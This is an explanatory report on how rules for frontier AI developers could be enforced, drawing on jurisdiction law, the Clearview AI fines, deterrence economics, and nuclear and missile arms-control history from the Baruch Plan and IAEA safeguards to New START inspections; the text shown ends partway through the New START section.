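# Enforcing Rules on Advanced AI: What Is Missing, and What Nuclear and Arms Control Show

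## What enforcement means and who can compel an AI developer

Enforcement means making a party obey a rule, or face consequences for breaking it, by imposing penalties or withdrawing something the party needs. In advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the parties are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The rules address the harm those models might do, for example by specifying how a developer must test a model or what it must disclose. States have faced a similar problem with nuclear, missile, biological and chemical weapons, and much of the thinking about AI draws on that experience.

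Some governments can punish the AI developers within their reach, but no government can compel all developers, and no international body can compel any of them by its own power. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, judges that most international institutions lack the means to constrain the states and companies that lead in AI. Baker (2024) surveyed international initiatives on AI in *International law and advanced AI* and found that most were still "soft law", meaning declarations and guidelines without binding force. Chatham House sees no substantial progress since then.

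### From a rule to a penalty

Five things have to happen before a rule has any force against someone unwilling to follow it.

1. A body with authority over the party makes a binding rule.
2. Someone detects the breach.
3. A court, regulator or treaty body formally finds that the breach took place.
4. That body, or another, sets a penalty.
5. Someone with power over the party's money, premises, products or supplies carries the penalty out.

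The case of the American company Clearview AI shows why the last of these matters. Clearview sells police forces a face-recognition service built on photographs it gathered from the internet. The Dutch data-protection authority investigated on its own initiative and after complaints. It found that Clearview was processing the personal data of people in the Netherlands without a legal basis, in breach of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board summarises the decision in *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported a threat of up to €5.1 million more if the company did not stop. There was a rule, a detected breach, a finding and a penalty, but Clearview's chief legal officer replied, in a statement carried by Biometric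 Update, that the company had no place of business and no customers in the EU, and that the decision was "unenforceable". France had already fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and fined it again in May 2023 for not paying.

If an earlier step is missing, the rule fails sooner. Clearview could not have breached the GDPR if it did not cover foreign firms, and the company is making roughly that argument in Britain. The Court of Appeal set aside 19 to 21 October 2026 for a case about a £7.5 million fine and how far British law extends to firms abroad, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour, as Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If nobody had complained or looked, the authorities would not have known whose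 faces were in the database. They also needed a finding before they could lawfully impose a fine, and if they had stopped at the finding, Clearview would have faced only some embarrassment.

A regulator can wait a long time to collect a fine, even from a company with operations in its own country. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several American technology companies, has levied about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish courts must confirm each fine before it falls due, so the companies are not defying the regulator and may yet pay.

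Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. It covers detecting violations and preparing the finding, but not punishment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as a way of giving one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, and treats enforcement separately, as what the parties do about a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, verifies but cannot itself impose sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) separate the two less strictly in *How to Catch a GPU*, dividing an international AI agreement into its rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms that both verify and enforce. This overlap has some basis, since a chip that stops working unless an authority renews its permission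 to run would do both.

### Jurisdiction

Clearview's defence is about jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make rules for a person or company, to judge them and to compel them. International law treats these powers differently. The principles still come from the *Lotus* case, a 1927 judgment about a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship (Kamminga, 2020, *Extraterritoriality*). A state may make rules for conduct abroad, and its courts may judge that conduct, if the state has a sufficient connection with it. Nationality is one such connection, so a state may regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Another is the effect of the conduct within the state. In 1945 an American court held that a state may impose liability for foreign conduct that has consequences inside its borders, and the EU has since relied on the same idea in competition cases against Amazon,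 Apple, Facebook and Google. States disagree about exactly how far this effects principle extends.

The rule on compulsion is much simpler. Kamminga writes that enforcement on another state's territory without that state's consent is "absolutely unlawful". A Dutch regulator can fine a New York company, but Dutch bailiffs cannot go to New York to collect the fine. They would need American help, and states usually arrange such help by agreement, as EU members have done for civil judgments.

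Within its own borders, a state can freeze a bank account, close a data centre or bar a product from sale. It can also reach firms outside its borders through firms that operate inside them. When an EU ban on AI apps that produce fake nude images took effect in December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million, the European Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. How much influence these powers give a state depends on how much the developer wants access to its market, because giving up a small country's customers can cost a company less than redesigning its models.

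Other governments may also resist. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Affected states protested and used blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with a foreign measure. A company subject to both the measure and a blocking statute cannot obey one without breaking the other. The United States eventually suspended enforcement.

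### Where the developers and chip makers are

Only a few firms develop the most advanced AI, and they are concentrated in a few places. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in California, though Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are in Hangzhou and Beijing. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is also based in California, but other companies manufacture its chips.

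As Chatham House says, the companies that build AI models and cloud services are overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. It says the same of companies that build chips, but the supply chain described by Koopmanschap and Barten shows that chip manufacture is spread more widely. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

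The US government can close a laboratory in San Francisco and the Chinese government can close one in Hangzhou, but neither can close a laboratory in the other's country. Some American states have their own laws for AI developers, with the same territorial limits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands host none of the leading developers, but each can cut off part of the chip supply that most of them need. This enforcement by withdrawal can work even on a company with no assets to seize in the country applying the pressure. It works less well once the company has the chips or can get them elsewhere.

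Legal power is also of little use to a government that cannot see what it is regulating or does not want to regulate it. According to Chatham House, regulators largely rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, whereas industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept outside access to its developers' confidential models and training processes.

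### Treaties and the Security Council

States that want one rule for everybody usually write a treaty, but under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state outside a treaty has no obligations under it unless it expressly accepts them in writing. A treaty rule can also bind outsiders once states recognise it as customary law. States cannot impose a treaty through an unlawful threat or use of force, because that makes the treaty void. Many treaties have a clause that lets states leave. Where a treaty has no such clause but the right to withdraw is implicit, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice.

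Under the Vienna Convention, the main remedy for a serious breach is to release the other parties from their own obligations. They may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any one of them may suspend its own performance. A secret training run during an agreed pause on AI development would probably qualify. If two rivals each prefer a mutual pause to a race, the threat that the other will stop complying may be enough to keep each honest. But carrying out that threat ends the restraint the treaty was meant to secure.

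A treaty on AI would be between states, but companies carry out most of the conduct it would regulate, so governments would have to turn it into domestic law. Baker notes that a treaty could instead, less commonly, place duties directly on corporations, but that states would probably still have to enforce them.

The United Nations (UN) Security Council can bind states without their fresh consent because every member agreed on joining, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. To use its strongest powers, in Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose sanctions, which can include a complete break in trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers sanctions inadequate, it may turn to armed force (Article 42). The UN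 has no armed forces at its disposal, so the Council authorises others to act, as the organisation explains in *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*. Sanctions also depend on member states, whose customs offices and banks have to apply them.

A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The two countries with most of the leading developers are both permanent members, and they can also veto sanctions against friendly states. The Council could legally act against a state that no permanent member protects, if it decided that AI development there threatened the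 peace. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, can only recommend measures to states.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose that all five steps are in place. Whether the rule then changes anyone's behaviour depends on what a would-be violator expects. A violator who simply weighs costs against benefits will comply only if

*d × s × F > G*

Here *G* is what the party gains by breaking the rule instead of keeping it, *d* is the chance of detection, *s* is the chance that a detected violation leads to a penalty, and *F* is the violator's loss from the penalty. Compared with keeping the rule, breaking it brings a gain of *G* and an expected loss of *d × s × F*. For example, a developer might save $200 million by skipping a required safety test. If regulators detect half of such violations and penalise 40% of those they detect, the chance of a fine is 0.2, and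 the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter the developer. If *s* is zero, as Clearview supposes it is in the Netherlands, no fine is large enough to deter a violation.

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its modern form. His *Crime and Punishment* (1974) combines the chances of detection and punishment into a single probability of conviction and assumes that people break the law when they expect to be better off. The multiplication above holds only for someone indifferent to risk. If an offender likes risk, raising the probability of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and the reverse is true if the offender dislikes risk. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in American states in which probability usually had the larger effect, but these are weak evidence about the boards of technology companies and even weaker evidence about governments.

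Becker also counts the cost of enforcement. Catching more offenders requires spending on police and courts, while a bigger fine costs the public almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in theory is to catch very few and fine them enormously. This reasoning no longer applies when the penalty has an upper limit, as it does for a company, which cannot pay more than it has.

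*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same logic to data protection in India and adds a term for reputation. In its example, a company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying. It risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in lost reputation, with a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and sanctions it. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the saving, and compliance would pay even if the chance were only 3 per cent. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, which is true with these illustrative numbers. But if the gain exceeded 3.5 billion rupees, even certain detection would not deter the company. Chatham House describes American and Chinese leaders as pursuing a strategic advantage that no rival could match, and it is hard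 to think of a fine that would outweigh that.

Reputation matters more to some firms than to others. A company that sells chatbots to the public has more to lose from a finding against it than one that sells to police forces abroad.

Wrongful penalties make the condition harder to meet. If a party that keeps the rule still has a chance *e* of being penalised, compliance has an expected cost, and the requirement becomes *(d × s − e) × F > G*. In the example of the skipped safety test, a 5 per cent chance of wrongful punishment would raise the necessary fine from $1 billion to about $1.33 billion. Deterrence also depends on violators' own estimates of the chance of punishment, which can be wrong, and a developer that breaks a rule through carelessness has made no estimate.

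Domestic politics affects both sides of the inequality. A leader may win support at home by defying foreign inspectors, which adds to *G*. If the government that ought to punish has exporters who would lose business, or an industry lobbying it to hold back, *s* falls however good the evidence is.

The formula also leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier development between two rival powers, each of which can respond to cheating only by restarting its own programme. For the pause to hold, monitoring has to make secret advances unprofitable and detect them while the other side can still respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's worked example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six by month 24, and the agreement can no longer sustain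 itself after month 18.9. The exact month is uncertain because the inputs are assumed, but the shrinking time to respond follows from the growth in computing power.

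## 1945–1972: Nuclear inspections without the power to punish

The worry that a cheater could win before anyone reacted is much older than AI. In January 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping nuclear energy peaceful. The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan on 14 June in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He estimated that a state which seized a civil nuclear plant could have a bomb in 12 months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted the world to agree on the punishment before any such seizure happened.

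### The Baruch Plan

Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that made bomb-grade material, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. States could still run research reactors and other safer projects under its licence and inspection. International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a plutonium plant, finding any other would prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what a government was doing with the plutonium.

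This part of the plan came from a report that two groups, led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written earlier that year. The punishments were Baruch's addition. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed;
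- interfering with its work;
- running a dangerous project without its licence.

No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the addition, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress. They thought sanctions were unworkable in the politics of the day and saw their own plan as a warning system. One of them illustrated it with an imaginary country, Ruritania, whose ruler sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and take over a plant. The ruler needs about a year to make a bomb, and during that year the other members go to war with him using conventional weapons. Baruch thought that there might be as little as three months' warning, and that a warning without an agreed response gave little security.

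Baruch's position on the veto also reversed American policy. The United States had strongly supported the veto in the UN Charter negotiations because it would not let the Security Council order American troops into action without American consent. Baruch stressed that his exception to the veto covered only atomic energy, but he was asking the Soviet Union to accept what the United States had refused a year earlier. Delegates applauded the speech, but TIME reported that they privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" afterward.

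The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal that put disarmament before inspection. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months and pass domestic laws to punish violators. Measures to check compliance would follow once the convention was in force, according to the US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI. Under the American plan, controls would be introduced in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs only when the system was working. That plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits and plants to foreigners while its rival still had the bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

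Gromyko rejected any weakening of the veto. Soviet delegates also objected that international ownership denied states' sovereignty and would let a foreign body hold back a country's economic development. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, condemned the whole plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. On 30 December 1946 the commission nevertheless adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent it back. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work, and the General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6. The talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

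Wu reports a missed opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases" and the American side never explored which cases those might be. But a compromise on voting would probably not have been enough for an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he and Molotov worked on a Soviet alternative that would look reasonable beside the American plan. Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. This is one participant's recollection, but it is consistent with the crash programme.

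The veto clause would also have done less than Baruch hoped. He accepted that the final penalty might be war, and removing the veto would not have made a war against a great power any easier to fight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Another attributes it to the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance, and concludes that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it freezes one country's technological lead.

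### What the IAEA can do about a violation

In 1957, states instead created the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. It owns none of the dangerous plants and cannot bypass the Security Council veto. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a violation.

Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it immediately. The Board must also report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the last steps can happen one after another or together.

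The rules make all of this compulsory, but governments decide whether a state is in non-compliance, and Article XII.C sets no deadline for that decision or for the report. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after finding it in non-compliance, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Russia and China voted against but could not block the report, because no state has a veto on the Board, though both have one in the Security Council.

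If the state does not fully correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may order the Agency or its members to reduce or suspend nuclear assistance to it, and may call for the return of materials and equipment already supplied. If a state persistently violates its obligations, the General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend its membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

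These measures can hurt a state that depends on imported fuel or foreign engineers. The Statute's drafters expected many states to be in that position, with the IAEA itself as a major supplier, so Article XII refers throughout to the "recipient State". The Board can withdraw little from a government that has built its own plants and mined its own uranium. The Agency cannot fine a state, seize its material or close a plant. Stronger penalties have to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

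The drafters did include one idea closer to Baruch's. To prevent stockpiling, the Agency may require states to deposit with it any surplus plutonium or enriched uranium from projects under its safeguards. States never turned this into a general system of international storage.

The Board has seldom had to use the procedure. VCDNP, a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to June 2022 (VCDNP, 2022).

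### The 1968 bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), not IAEA membership, obliges a state to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

The treaty divides states into two classes, according to whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. Every other party promises not to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to share it as fully as possible. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

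Article III, which the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* quotes, requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The five nuclear powers have no such duty, but they have volunteered lists of facilities from which the IAEA may choose some to inspect.

Article III also forbids parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. This gives a state that wants foreign reactors a commercial reason to accept inspection. In 1971, exporting states began meeting to agree on what the rule covered. Their group became the Zangger Committee, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group later added more controls.

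One work in Hatz's review explains why this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By the 1960s both superpowers could destroy each other, and both gained from keeping other states from getting the bomb. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit inspectors to its arsenal. This made the treaty unequal, and states without the bomb have complained about that ever since.

Article X also lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must tell the other parties and the Security Council what those events are, but it alone decides whether they meet this test. The Vienna Convention's default notice period is twelve months.

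A state's safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty. A government can therefore build enrichment plants and stockpile nuclear material under inspection, then give notice of withdrawal. If it waits out the three-month notice period before turning to weapons, the treaty gives the other parties no way to penalize it.

### Declarations, seals and cameras

The details of inspection are in a model agreement that diplomats call INFCIRC/153, whose full title begins *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). The method comes from bookkeeping. The state declares what nuclear material it has, the operators keep accounts, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts against the material itself.

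The state's initial report lists all its nuclear material subject to safeguards and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also gives the IAEA the design of each facility, and inspectors may visit to check that the facility matches it. For a new facility, the state provides the design before nuclear material enters. The inspectors then divide the facility into "material balance areas", zones in which they can measure everything that enters and leaves. The state reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. From time to time, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring all the material there.

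The central calculation for each area is

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left according to its records. If the measured inventory is 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipework, or the difference may be due to measurement errors.

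Inspectors need a standard for how much missing nuclear material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls this threshold the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The glossary also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon.

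| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in oxides and other compounds | as for the metals | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | as for the metals | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

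These times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised the process and made the other parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for other states to react, so the conversion times determine how often inspectors should come. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) confirms that the detection goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. That is three or four times as long as a well-prepared state would need to shape uranium metal into bomb parts. NPEC, a non-proliferation policy group in Washington, notes that the Agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

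### Eighty kilograms in doubt

Accounting works well for items that operators can count, such as sealed fuel rods in a power station, but much less well in a plant that dissolves used fuel and handles plutonium as liquid and powder. If such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, is in doubt at the end of the year. The missing 40 kg in the example above, or five significant quantities, would be well within the normal error.

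Limiting false alarms makes theft even harder to detect. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation of the error, and inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they can raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the alarm to have a 95% chance of sounding. With a lower threshold, inspectors would catch smaller thefts but accuse more honest operators.

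More frequent inventories help because the same plant handles only about 667 kg in a month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a full inventory usually means stopping the process and cleaning out the equipment. A thief can also take a little each month, which the IAEA calls "protracted diversion". Random monthly errors partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg over the year, but errors from a scale that always reads 1% wrong add up to the full 80 kg.

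INFCIRC/153 therefore combines accounting with "containment and surveillance". Inspectors put tamper-indicating seals on containers and install cameras where someone could remove material. Other instruments, described in an older IAEA paper, register movement, radiation or a reactor's power. These measures cover the routes by which plutonium could leave, so a thief who took less plutonium than the measurement error would still have to get past a camera or break a seal. They do not reduce the 80 kg uncertainty itself. Inspectors can also calibrate instruments, take independent measurements and have duplicate samples analysed. They compare what one plant shipped with what the next one received.

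The IAEA's glossary lists ways to defeat these checks. An operator can falsify records, replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the inspection. Random sampling and visits to several plants at once make such tricks riskier, but the Agency promises only "credible" assurance and says absolute assurance is impossible.

The inspected states limited what inspectors could do. A government can refuse individual inspectors, although the IAEA's Board may take up repeated refusals. Routine inspections take place at agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The IAEA may ask only for the information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, under an arrangement with the IAEA.

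A special inspection can go further when the state's explanations are inadequate, but inspectors need some reason to ask for one. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it, yet its routine procedures start from what the state declares. Iraq's hidden programme exposed that weakness in 1991, and an Additional Protocol in 1997 gave inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

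Under INFCIRC/153, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no material was diverted. It must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure the Board, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. Without having to prove diversion, the Board can therefore report a government that locks inspectors out.

### Euratom and the fuel company

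Western Europe has had a much stronger system since 1957. The treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community, Euratom, lets the European Commission inspect nuclear companies and punish them itself. Article 83 lists the sanctions in order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
3. placing the company for up to four months under an outside administrator or board, whom the Commission and the member state appoint together;
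4. the withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material.

Member states must ensure that the sanctions are carried out. The treaty also makes Euratom the legal owner of the bomb-usable and enriched material in its civil industry, and companies have the right to use it. This is a weak regional version of the international ownership Baruch proposed, so the Commission can take away material that a company never fully owned.

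In August 1990 the Commission used the third sanction, putting Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany, under outside administration for four months. Enriched uranium had left the plant for the United States without the proper records. Nobody suspected the company of building a bomb, and fuel of that kind is too weakly enriched for one. The company challenged the decision, and the European Court of Justice upheld it in 1993.

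If an IAEA inspector had found the same faulty records, the report would have gone to the Board, which would have addressed the German government. The Commission could act directly against the company because the member states had given it jurisdiction over firms on their territory, and German authorities and courts would back its decision. The company also had a business to protect and could not have run that plant anywhere else.

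These sanctions would be far weaker against a government that had itself decided to build a bomb, because the Commission needs that government to help appoint the administrator and enforce the decision. France and Britain also ran military programmes outside Euratom's safeguards. The Lingen case is good evidence that an international body can discipline companies when their governments agree to it, but it provides little evidence about how to discipline the governments.

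### The size and cost of safeguards today

The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. The Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications that year, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. In 2024 its inspectors visited over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

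The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. For 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, according to an EU statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. It was still evaluating whether 63 other states that had also accepted the Additional Protocol had any undeclared material. For 2024, the IAEA said it could draw no conclusion for 15 states with very little nuclear material because they still used an outdated agreement that limits inspection.

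Safeguards cost the Agency's regular budget roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, which is little for a worldwide inspection system, yet members pay late. The United States and China together owe roughly $250 million, or 45 per cent of the Agency's annual budget, and both have increasingly missed their due dates, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. In October, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described American limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation bodies that the State Department credits with advancing national security.

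Under the Statute, a member loses its vote once its unpaid contributions equal two full years' dues. A large contributor can therefore withhold more than a year's dues and still vote on the Agency's budget and on findings of non-compliance.

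## 1972–2026: Missile, biological and chemical weapons treaties

The IAEA has inspectors and a board that can find a state in breach, but it has few ways to punish that state. Other arms treaties divide inspection, judgment and punishment differently, and governments have suspected cheating under each arrangement described below.

| Treaties | Who gathers evidence | Who decides whether a party has cheated | Penalties in the treaty |
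|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties | Each party, by satellite and later also by inspection | Each party for itself | None, but the other side may stop complying too |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Each party, with its own intelligence | The UN Security Council, if a party complains | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | The members, by vote | Loss of voting and other rights, recommended sanctions, referral to the UN |

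### Satellites and a private commission

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement, part of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Neither provided for inspections. Each side relied on "national technical means", mostly photographic satellites, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

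The negotiators chose limits that could be checked with satellite images. A missile can be kept under a roof, but silos under construction and submarines in shipyards are hard to hide. SALT I therefore counted silos and submarine launch tubes instead of missiles. It did not limit warheads, because satellite images could not show how many each missile carried.

Questions about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission could not overrule either side or order it to do anything, but it cleared up several disputes in the 1970s. American officials asked about some new Soviet silos, which turned out to be for launch control. Soviet officials complained about shelters over American silos, and the United States made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late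 in dismantling 41 old launchers and agreed not to begin sea trials of new missile submarines until it had caught up.

Both governments wanted the agreements to survive, and the accused side could easily explain or correct the problems raised in these complaints. The next big dispute was about a radar the size of a large office block.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar further inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. Such radars take years to build, so banning them gave each side plenty of warning if the other began preparing such a defence. In mid-1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. The Soviet government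 said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

Both sides agreed that the radar existed but disputed its purpose, and the commission had no way to settle the question. The United States could have declared a serious breach and left the treaty, but this would have freed the Soviet Union to build as many missile defences as it liked. Ronald Reagan's government instead publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, and later made clear that it would agree to no new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped construction and let American congressmen look around the site. The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

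So a great power gave up a violation without a court ruling or a fine, apparently because it wanted something else from the United States. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed, because Gorbachev was reversing many other Soviet policies at the time. The United States could also safely wait six years for the admission, because the radar never operated and could not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage by itself.

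The ABM Treaty ended when the United States withdrew lawfully, without any accusation of cheating, because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. They exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and could return at short notice to bases that had closed.

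American inspectors were also stationed permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region. The factory made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the inspectors measured large loads leaving the factory and could X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because any banned missile found after 1991 proved a violation. However, the inspections covered only listed sites and ended in 2001, after 13 years, as the treaty required.

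New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was harder to check because it limited weapons instead of banning them. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged figures for their forces twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identification number, and notified each other when one moved or changed status.

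Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to conceal their design.

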